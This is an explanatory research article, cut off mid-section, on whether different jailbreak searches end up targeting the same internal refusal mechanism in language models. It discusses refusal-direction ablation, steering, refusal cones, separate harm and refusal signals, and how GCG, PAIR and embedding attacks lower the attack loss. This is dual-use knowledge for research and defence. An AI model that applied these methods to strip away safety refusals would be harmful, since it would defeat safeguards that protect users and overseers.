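# Convergence of jailbreak searches in a language model's activation space

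## What it means for jailbreak searches to converge

A jailbreak is a change to the input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as role-play. In a jailbreak search, a program changes the input, scores the result, keeps what scored well and tries again. A discrete search edits text, either one token at a time or a whole prompt at once. A continuous search adjusts the lists of numbers that the model processes in place of words, and the results need not correspond to any word.

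Convergence is the hypothesis that successful jailbreaks do something similar inside the model, even though the methods have little in common on the surface. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists seven types, including attacks guided by a model's output probabilities, attacks written by a second language model, and attacks on weak spots such as poorly covered languages. The word "convergence" covers claims of very different strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

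### From text to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data become more abstract from layer to layer as the network combines simple learned features into more complex ones. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one token position after one layer. Here h(x) denotes the activation for a prompt x, which is a point in a space that often has several thousand dimensions.

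After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text and repeats the process. The end of the prompt is therefore a natural place to look for the difference between a model about to refuse and one about to comply. Because activations are points, we can subtract one from another, measure the distance between them, or check whether two shifts point in the same direction.

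Models learn to refuse during post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI's models traditionally learned what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls a refusal boundary, which means they either complied fully or declined outright, depending on the user's intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so the model can also give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. Sorting responses into refusal and compliance is therefore a simplification for some recent models, especially on requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. Jailbreaks are still a problem. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed attacks on AI agents, conclude that a model that firmly refuses plain harmful requests is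 not necessarily robust to disguised ones.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance: the harmful intent stays the same, only the surface form changes, and yet the output moves away from refusal. That description suggests a measurement. Take a plain request and the same request as some search has disguised it, run the model on both, and subtract:

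shift = h(disguised request) − h(plain request)

That search's jailbreak vector is the mean of these shifts over many requests. Most claims about convergence are about these shifts or the points where they end.

### How researchers decide that an attack has worked

Comparing successful jailbreaks requires first identifying them, and mistakes in that step carry over into the comparison. The easiest method is a keyword list, where a program counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a fixed set of refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses thirty phrases and a minimum length of ten characters. The list misses refusals in unusual wording and can count gibberish as a success.

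While they run, many searches rely on an exact target instead: a fixed opening for the reply that signals agreement. The quantity that the search lowers, the attack loss, is then

L(x) = −log p(t | x)

where p(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to the target t after the prompt x. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, the loss registers partial progress. But a model can produce the agreeable opening and decline in the next sentence. An exact target also complicates the question of convergence. Two searches that push toward the same opening words must end in states that predict the same next tokens, so some of the similarity near the last layer comes from the experimenter's choice of target and tells us little about the model.

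A judge model is a trained classifier or a second language model that assesses the reply. One common rubric gives a refusal 0 and rates any other reply from 1 to 5 on how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). The score for those other replies is (s + c − 2)/8, which runs from 0 to 1. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) counted scores above 0.5 as successes and compared the rubric with a keyword list. They tested an attack that translates requests into little-used languages, and its success rate was 96.0% by the keyword list and 2.7% by the rubric. When they inspected 50 replies from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

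These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply, as scored by a stated judge. The number of attempts also matters. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average over all attempts from the rate that counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the any-of-N rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, even though no single attempt is more effective.

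For work on activations, false positives are probably a bigger problem than false negatives. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. On a set of 330 replies that contained no outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge had a precision of 64.7%, meaning people had labelled about a third of its "successes" as failures. A researcher who averaged the activations behind those successes would be including many prompts that didn't jailbreak the model.

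### Valleys, basins and the rule of motion

The idea of a basin comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. On a surface with two valleys separated by a ridge, a ball that always creeps straight downhill ends up at the lowest point, or minimum, of whichever valley it starts in. All the starting points that lead to a given minimum make up its basin of attraction. The minimum is an attractor because a ball nudged slightly away from it rolls back.

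A basin is hard to define because it depends on the rule by which the ball moves as well as on the surface. For example, the surface L(x) = (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. A ball that creeps downhill from x = 1.6 comes to rest at 1. If the ball instead moves downhill in jumps whose length is 0.2 times the steepness of the slope, its first jump lands near −0.4, on the far side of the ridge, and it settles at −1. The same starting point on the same surface therefore belongs to a different basin under each rule.

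Physicists and chemists have measured how often different algorithms reach different minima from the same starting point. In *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) ran several standard algorithms on a system of three atoms with four minima. Between about 4% and 23% of runs ended in a different minimum from the one steepest descent finds, depending on the algorithm and its settings. The disagreement gets worse with more dimensions. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) found that with more than about 64 soft disks, two popular optimizers almost never reached the minimum that accurate steepest descent reaches. These percentages should not be applied to prompts. But a language model's input has far more coordinates than 64 disks do, so there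 is no default reason to expect two different search rules to finish in the same place.

How surprising it would be for jailbreak searches to converge depends on the shape of the loss surface. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a neural network is trained on a surface with one valley, the choice of optimizer affects only the speed, but when there are several valleys, it can determine which minimum the training reaches. The same logic applies to jailbreak searches, although they change the model's inputs rather than its weights. Agreement between searches needs an explanation if the attack loss has many valleys, whereas all competent searches would reach a single valley, so their agreement there would tell us nothing about the searches.

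Discussions of jailbreaks involve two kinds of basin, either of which could exist without the other. A loss basin is a set of inputs from which a given search rule descends to the same minimum of the attack loss. An activation basin is a region of activation space toward which the model's later layers pull nearby activations. The layers take the place of the search rule, and each layer moves the activation one step.

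### Four readings of convergence

The weakest reading of convergence is a *shared crossing*, in which every successful jailbreak ends on the compliant side of the line between refusing and complying. This is true by definition, because an attack that left the model refusing would not count as a success. An apparent exception would only show that the judge had made a mistake. Some impressive-looking evidence supports only this reading. For example, a classifier might distinguish successful jailbreaks from refused prompts by their activations. But the activations must differ somewhere if the model is about to produce different words, so the classifier's success may show only that the attacks worked.

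Searches have a *shared direction* if the shifts they produce, their jailbreak vectors, have a substantial common component. One candidate for that component is the refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Researchers usually measure how closely two vectors align by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016, so almost any measured value looks large compared with chance.

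Evidence for a shared direction would be a cosine between successful shifts well above the cosines for failed attempts and for harmless edits of similar length. A cosine above chance is not enough, because any long addition to a prompt may shift the activations in some common way, whether or not it breaks the refusal. Crossing the refusal boundary also guarantees a little agreement, at least where the boundary is flat. If a fraction f of the length of each shift points straight across the boundary and the rest is unrelated, the cosine between two shifts is f², which is 0.04 for f = 0.2 and 0.64 for f = 0.8. Steering, which means adding a vector to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, would give stronger evidence. If subtracting one search's jailbreak vector restored refusal on prompts where another search had succeeded, the component the two vectors share would be helping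 to cause the jailbreaks. The shared-direction reading fails if the vectors are nearly at right angles after removing what the failed attempts also share, or if steering against one search has no effect on the others' jailbreaks.

Searches converge on a *shared region* if their endpoints lie close together compared with the activations of ordinary prompts. For a single request, all searches start from the same activation, so endpoints that are close together relative to the length of the shifts imply nearly parallel shifts. Across requests, the starting activations differ, so either can occur without the other. For example, two people who each walk ten kilometres north from different cities move in the same direction but get no nearer to each other. Xu and colleagues define "depth of disruption" as the distance between the mean activation of an attack's successes and the mean activation of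 its failures. Researchers could adapt this measure by applying the formula to the successes of two searches, which gives the distance between their centres. The spread needs reporting too, because centres can coincide while the points around them scatter widely.

Evidence for a shared region would be that successful jailbreaks from different searches lie closer to one another than ordinary answered prompts do, or that a detector trained on one search's successes also detects those of a search it was not trained on. A separate cluster for each search would be evidence against it. So would successes scattered as widely as ordinary answered prompts, because that would mean the compliant side of activation space is large and the attacks land all over it.

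Searches share a *basin* if they start far apart, move toward the same place, and would return to it after a disturbance. Closeness alone cannot establish this. Searches often begin from the same plain request and stop as soon as they succeed, so their endpoints may sit together just past the nearest stretch of the boundary even if nothing pulls them there. A proper test varies the starting points, lets each search continue after its first success, and disturbs the result to see whether it returns. For a loss basin, researchers can also look for a path between two solutions along which the loss stays low. If every path must cross a rise in loss, that rise is a loss barrier, and it separates the solutions. For an activation basin, the test is to push an activation off its course at one layer and measure whether later layers shrink the difference. The searches do not share a basin if the starting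 point determines the endpoint, or if disturbed solutions move to other minima. Failing to find a low-loss path is weaker evidence against a shared basin, because the search for paths may have been poor.

Discrete and continuous searches are also hard to compare because a minimum means something different for each. A token-swapping search stops at an input that no available swap improves, but a continuous search could often reduce the loss further from the same point. Testing whether the two share a loss basin therefore requires choosing a common descent rule and following it from both endpoints. Asenjo and colleagues used steepest descent as their reference rule.

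### Why a defender needs to know which reading holds

If successful attacks share only a crossing, a defender can use that knowledge only to check the output. If they share a direction, the defender can monitor it or steer against it, which gives protection for as long as attacks have to use that direction. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, will look for a crossing that uses less of it. If successful attacks occupy a shared region, a detector trained on old attacks may catch new ones, but it will also raise false alarms wherever harmless prompts lie in the same region.

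A shared basin would be the most useful form of convergence. If searches from many starting points end in a few places, a defender could try to reshape those places and could predict roughly where new searches will end. Attackers would benefit too, since a search that uses little compute would find much the same weakness as one that uses a lot. A defender who mistakes a shared direction for a shared basin may fix only one of many basins, then test the fix with the same searches that led there. The attack success rate would drop, but a search with a different starting point or rule could still reach another basin.

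## Refusal as a common internal target

The main reason to expect convergence is that refusal seems to depend on only a few of a model's internal dimensions. Suppose that, at some layer, the probability of refusal depends on the activation h only through k numbers:

P(refusal) = g(Wh)

Here W is a matrix with k rows, which extracts the k numbers from the activation h, and g turns them into a probability of refusal. If h has 4,096 coordinates and k is 1, the activation can move in 4,095 independent directions without affecting refusal. An edit to the prompt can change the probability of refusal only if it changes Wh. Every successful search must therefore change Wh, even if it has no access to the activations.

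If refusal depends on one dimension of activation space and becomes more likely as the activation's value along it rises, every jailbreak search has to lower that value, so the resulting shifts in activation have a component in common. If refusal depends on five dimensions, one search might lower the value along the first and another the value along the fourth. In both cases, the other dimensions are free to vary, and movement along them may account for most of the length of each shift. The expected convergence therefore depends on how many dimensions refusal uses and whether a search has to change all of them.

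### The single refusal direction

In 2024 the best evidence pointed to a single dimension. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied thirteen openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions (the set H) and 128 harmless ones (the set B), and took the difference in means:

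r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over x in H − (1/|B|) Σ h(x) over x in B

Averaging cancels much of what varies between requests, such as topic and wording, and keeps what distinguishes the two sets. The calculation gives one candidate vector for each layer and each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

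They then tested whether the vector had any influence on behaviour. To remove it, they scaled r to length 1 (written r̂) and subtracted each activation's component along it, at every layer and token position:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they began answering them once the direction r was removed. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

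An equivalent edit to a model's weights makes the removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own judge model. The table gives the attack success rates for these models and for GCG, a discrete search that swaps tokens to optimize a separate attack for each request.

| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG |
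|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | – |

For Qwen, removing one direction worked about as well as optimizing an attack for every request. But with Llama 2's default system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) in place, the 70B model complied with only 4.4% of requests even after the direction was removed. Something other than the direction was apparently still preventing harmful answers. The wording of the system prompt did not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

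### Does every jailbreak have to lower it?

If refusal stops when r is removed, then refusal needs r, and suppressing r is one way to jailbreak the model. The removal test doesn't show that every jailbreak suppresses r, because refusal may need other things as well, and an attack could target those instead. The addition test, by contrast, supports convergence. If a strong component along r always produces a refusal, then any prompt that gets an answer must have weakened that component. But Arditi and colleagues added r to ordinary harmless requests, and the argument requires the same result when the prompt contains a jailbreak.

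"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines one jailbreak, a string of tokens that bypassed refusal in Qwen 1.8B when appended to many different requests. On 128 harmful instructions, the last token's activation kept a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction r when a random string of the same length was appended. The adversarial string lowered the similarity to about the level of harmless requests. The paper also examines the eight attention heads, components that carry information between token positions, that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial string present, these heads attended to the string instead of the harmful instruction. This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence comes from one string and one small model.

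*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The four attacks were GCG, PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the prompt), AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and a set of human-written templates. Successful prompts from each attack shifted the activations against the refusal direction, and the alignment was well above a baseline that used random splits of the same prompts.

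Yu and colleagues then took the successful prompts and reset the component along r to its average value on plain harmful requests, leaving everything else about the activation as the attack had made it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + c r̂

where c is that average value. Resetting this one number disabled nearly all of the jailbreaks, for all four attacks and all three models. The attacks' other effects on the activations were therefore not enough to produce compliance by themselves. This is the best support for a common target, since the four methods of attack have so little in common. It leaves open how closely their jailbreak vectors resemble one another.

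The refusal direction also controls refusal in more recent models, though not always completely. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that adding a model's own refusal direction to a prompt raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points across eight models. Smaller doses always had a smaller effect, and random directions of the same length changed the rate by at most 2 points. When an inserted passage had made a model refuse more often, subtracting the direction undid 41% of the rise in a Llama model and 92% in two other models. The rest of the rise may have remained because the dose was too small or because some refusals don't depend on this direction.

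### Where one direction falls short

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof. They named the vector the "refusal direction" for its effect, and said it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Later researchers have mostly confirmed that such a direction exists and controls refusal, but have revised the idea that there is only one.

Models decline requests for many reasons, and the refusal direction depends on which refusals are averaged. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of request, including requests for help with crimes, requests too incomplete to answer and requests for things the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the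 same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased the refusal.

By contrast, removing any one of the eleven directions from Gemma reversed at most 14.1% of refusals in a pool of refused requests of all kinds. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds reversed 81.1%. The mixed direction also did best in the other two models, reversing 69.5% of refusals in Llama 3 and 87.1% in Qwen, although one of Qwen's individual directions reached 73.5%. Joad and colleagues concluded that the different kinds of refusal share a core but also have components of their own.

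The removal results matter more for convergence because a jailbreak has to remove a refusal. They are only weak evidence against a common target, because jailbreak searches start from harmful requests, and the directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

Models also differ in how well a single direction captures refusal. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for a direction that would predict and steer the decision to refuse in small Qwen models. The best single direction scored 0.73 as a predictor, compared with about 0.85 for a classifier that used the whole activation, and no single direction could steer the decision. In SmolLM2, another small model, one direction was essentially enough.

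*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that removing a single direction also eliminated refusals in OLMo-3 7B, although the model had refused only 25% of the time to begin with. The direction barely existed before post-training. Its cosine similarity with the equivalent direction in the base model was 0.155, compared with about 0.07 for a matched chance level. If post-training creates the refusal direction, a different training recipe could spread refusal over more dimensions, so the case for convergence may hold only for some models.

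Reblitz-Richardson also studied GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found that this reasoning could push the model toward either refusing or complying. The activation at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't determine whether such a model refuses. The strongest current models also reason before they answer, so findings about end-of-prompt activations may only partly apply to them.

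One of Reblitz-Richardson's measurements affects how we should read any comparison between attacks. It concerns the effective number of dimensions that activations occupy at the token where the model is about to start its reply. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, that number is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

which equals n when n axes share the variance equally. It came to between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models whose activations have thousands of coordinates. This fits the idea of a narrow target, but it also makes high cosines much more likely by chance. For random directions that follow the actual spread of activations at this token, Reblitz-Richardson put the 95th percentile at 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.4 between two attacks' shifts at this position would therefore be weak evidence of a shared direction.

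### Cones of refusal directions

Averaging over prompts gives only one direction per layer and position, so it may miss others that work equally well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusal when added and stop it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests.

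They then extended the search from single directions to cones. Given perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1, the cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors that define each cone so that every direction in it would control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions became worse at controlling refusal, more quickly in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

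If removing any direction in the cone can stop refusal, one attack could suppress b₁ and another b₂, and both could succeed with shifts at right angles to each other. But directions in a cone are quite similar on average, because their coefficients cannot be negative. Two random directions from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of about 0.70. High agreement between attacks is therefore compatible with several refusal directions, and a few pairs with low agreement would be more informative than the average.

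Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because a model's later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the latter also became weaker in later layers, and the same happened in reverse. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer,

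cos(h, a) = cos(h without b, a) and cos(h, b) = cos(h without a, b)

where "h without b" is the activation after removing b at that layer and all earlier ones. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network.

Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective than the ones before it. Removing several at once worked better than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more gave a higher attack success rate than removing the difference-in-means direction. This suggests that the directions affect refusal in different ways, but they could still feed into a single decision later in the network. If they do, attacks that looked unrelated in the middle layers would look similar in later layers.

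Wollschläger and colleagues ran GCG with an added reward for suppressing one of these other, independent directions. The resulting prompts suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction by hand. So a discrete search can reach an alternative target when it is rewarded for doing so, but this result doesn't show whether searches reach one without that reward. A stricter test would also hold the usual refusal direction at its normal level.

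These experiments may understate the variety of refusal mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same target replies. They had produced those replies by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction.

### Detecting harm and carrying out refusal

A model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two sets can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

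Zhao and colleagues found that accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests at the last token of the instruction, but closer to other accepted requests at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn. The earlier position thus seems to encode harm and the later one refusal. The difference in means at each position gives a harm direction and a refusal direction, and the cosine between them in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

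Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so this effect can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

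A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is the correct answer here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words that usually express refusal. The results for harmful requests fit that explanation, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No", the opposite of what a signal for harm should do.

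*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in 71 of 75 training runs, readings at the last token of the instruction along a harm direction mostly reflected which token that was. Harmful and harmless datasets may end their instructions differently, so a difference in readings between them may not reflect harm. The answers about harm are less open to this problem because they involve a change in behaviour, but comparisons that rely on readings alone should control for the last token.

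In *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, Zhang and Sun (2026) likewise split the single refusal direction into one part for detecting harm and one for carrying out refusal. They reported that suppressing both parts inside the model outperformed prominent jailbreak methods.

If refusal has two stages, a jailbreak can interfere with either. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, and that some left the harm signal strong. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found sharper differences between attacks when they measured both signals in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using successful prompts from three attacks. DAN, which gives the model a persona to play, lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. PAIR lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal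 active. The patterns were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with a single common target, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was on. It also seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that restoring the refusal direction disabled PAIR's jailbreaks. The disagreement may arise because the two teams used different models and measured different things. Yu and colleagues used a single harmful-minus-harmless vector, which could combine the harm and refusal signals that Chua and colleagues separated. If so, PAIR may have lowered the harm part of that vector, and restoring the vector would have brought the harm signal back. Nobody appears to have tested this by restoring the two signals one at a time on the same PAIR prompts.

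Chua and colleagues' comparison also covers only part of the question. Of the three attacks they compared, only PAIR searches for its prompts. They left out token-swapping searches because Arditi and colleagues had already studied one.

### A two-dimensional example

Even if refusal depended on exactly one number, successful attacks could look quite different from one another. Imagine a model whose activations have two coordinates and which refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1. A plain harmful request puts the activation at (3, 0). One search finds a prompt that moves it to (0.5, 2), and another finds a prompt that moves it to (0.5, −2). The shifts are

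a = (0.5, 2) − (3, 0) = (−2.5, 2)

b = (0.5, −2) − (3, 0) = (−2.5, −2)

Both searches lower the refusal coordinate by 2.5, but the cosine between their shifts is small:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = (6.25 − 4) / (√10.25 × √10.25) = 2.25 / 10.25 ≈ 0.22

The agreement on refusal contributes 6.25/10.25, or 0.61, and the disagreement on the other coordinate takes away 0.39.

Each shift is much closer to the direction that lowers refusal, (−1, 0), than to the other shift. Its cosine with that direction is 2.5/√10.25, or 0.78. If two shifts each have a cosine of c with some direction, the cosine between them can be anything from 2c² − 1 to 1. For c = 0.78 the minimum is 0.22, so the example is the worst case. For c = 0.5 the minimum is −0.5, so two attacks could both align moderately well with the removal of refusal and still point 120° apart. Yu and colleagues' finding that four attacks all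 align with the refusal direction therefore can't establish how well the attacks align with each other.

The searches share a crossing, since both end at a refusal coordinate of 0.5, below the threshold of 1. Whether they share a direction depends on the test. Their cosine similarity is only 0.22, but steering against one search defeats the other. Subtracting a from the second search's endpoint gives (0.5, −2) − (−2.5, 2) = (3, −4), where the model refuses again. Subtracting slightly more than a fifth of a would be enough, because the refusal coordinate only has to rise from 0.5 to just above 1. The searches' shared component therefore causes the jailbreaks, despite the low cosine similarity.

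It is doubtful that the two searches reached a shared region, because their endpoints are 4 units apart, more than the 3.2 units each search moved. If ordinary answered prompts all lie within 1 unit of (0, 0), the jailbreaks are outside that cluster on opposite sides, and a detector trained on one search could miss the other. But the endpoints are fairly close if answered prompts range from −10 to 10 on the second coordinate.

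The example does not support a shared basin. Suppose the attack loss depends only on the refusal coordinate. That coordinate stays at 0.5 along the straight line between the endpoints, so no loss barrier separates them. But the loss doesn't pull them together either. Moving the first endpoint to (0.5, 3) leaves the loss unchanged, so a downhill search would not move it back. Later layers might still bring the two activations closer together, but that wouldn't follow from the refusal threshold.

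The case for a common target would be weaker still if refusal had two stages. Suppose the model refuses only if a harm signal and a refusal signal both exceed 1, and that a plain harmful request starts at (3, 3). One search lowers the harm signal to 0.5 and another lowers the refusal signal to 0.5. Their shifts, (−2.5, 0) and (0, −2.5), have a cosine similarity of 0. Subtracting the first shift from the second search's endpoint gives (3, 0.5) − (−2.5, 0) = (5.5, 0.5), and the model still complies because the refusal signal is still too low. Although refusal depends on only two numbers here, the searches have nothing in common except that both cross from refusal to compliance.

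## How discrete and continuous searches move activations

The searches in that example moved the activations directly. A real search can change only the model's input, from which the layers compute the activations. The shifts a search can produce therefore depend on which input changes it is allowed to make and what signal guides it.

### One loss, several kinds of search

Many automatic searches lower the attack loss from the first section, which measures how improbable an agreeable opening is. For an opening t of n tokens, it is a sum:

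L(x) = −log p(t | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n

Much of this loss can come from the first token. Suppose a model that is about to refuse gives the first token of a four-token opening a probability of 0.01, and gives each later token 0.9 once the earlier ones are in place. The loss is about 4.92, of which 4.61 comes from the first token. If the search raises the first probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 1.01. In a case like this, the search lowers the loss mostly by changing the one prediction the model makes from its end-of-prompt activation.

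LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, describe a jailbreak search as the choice of a transformation T from an allowed set S:

T* = the T in S with the lowest L(T(x))

For a text attack, S might contain every way of adding ten tokens after the request. An embedding attack instead changes the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, so S allows any vectors in those ten places. Since every token has an embedding, the text attack's options are a subset of the embedding attack's, and the best continuous solution is always at least as good as the best discrete one. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so a discrete search chooses among about 10⁴⁵ separate ten-token strings, while a continuous search over the same ten places can adjust 40,960 numbers by any amount.

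| Kind of search | What it may change | What signal it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Token swaps guided by gradients (GCG) | Tokens in a string added to the request | The gradient of the loss, then the loss itself |
| Random search | Tokens in an added string | The loss |
| Evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | The wording of whole prompts | The loss of each prompt in a population |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR, TAP) | The wording of whole prompts | The target model's replies |
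| Embedding optimization | Input vectors | The gradient of the loss |
| Relaxation (PEZ, Soft-GCG) | Vectors that must end up as tokens | The gradient of the loss |

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, has to decide which of many thousands of swaps are worth trying. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss at e. The estimated change in the loss is

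ΔL ≈ g · (e′ − e)

GCG shortlists the token swaps with the largest estimated drop in loss, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, so it gets less accurate as the tokens get farther apart. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the dot product mixes up the direction of a swap with its size. For a gradient of length 1, a token at distance 1 whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the downhill direction scores 0.9. A token at distance 4 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.2, so GCG ranks it higher. GCG resembles gradient descent, but it moves in jumps whose lengths depend on the vocabulary, so it can end up in a different valley from a search that takes small steps, like the ball that jumped over a ridge in the first section.

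Later versions of GCG mostly keep this local search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists variants that change the target opening, start from a better string, penalize refusals, or insert the added tokens somewhere other than the end. Its own method runs several short searches and continues the promising ones. Similar activations from two such variants are weak evidence that different methods converge, because the variants share most of their search procedure.

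Random search makes changes and keeps those that lower the loss. AutoDAN maintains a population of readable prompts, recombines them and favours the ones with a low loss. Neither method needs a gradient, but both need the probabilities that the model assigns to the target opening.

PAIR uses a second language model to read the target's replies and rewrite the prompt. TAP extends this by exploring a tree of rewrites and pruning the weak branches. PAIR requires no access to the model's internals (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*), so it is a useful comparison for testing whether the shared loss causes the convergence. In Chua and colleagues' measurements, PAIR was the only attack that left the refusal signal active. Its different objective might be the reason, though its prompts also differ in style from those of the other attacks.

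Embedding optimization applies ordinary gradient descent to the input vectors. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) distinguishes changing the existing prompt's vectors from the best-known method, which adds new vectors after the prompt. Both require the model's weights, because a chat window accepts only text.

Relaxations try to get the speed of a continuous search and still finish with text. PEZ stores a continuous vector for each position, rounds it to the nearest token at every step, computes the gradient there and applies it to the unrounded vector. Cakar and colleagues' own method, Soft-GCG, stores a probability for every token v at every position and gives the model the weighted average of their embeddings:

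e = Σ p(v) e(v)

At first the average blends many tokens, but the search gradually concentrates the probability at each position on one token, until picking the most likely one changes little. Cakar and colleagues found PEZ ineffective for jailbreaks. In their tests on Llama 2, Soft-GCG matched or beat GCG's success rate and ran about 33 times faster, although they judged success by a keyword list. They did not compare the activations that the discrete and relaxed searches produced, so their results don't show whether the two converge.

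### Why continuous solutions fail when rounded

The obvious way to turn a continuous solution into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding. This often destroys the attack. Suppose the search has reached a minimum e*, and rounding moves it by δ. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the change in the loss depends on how sharply the surface curves:

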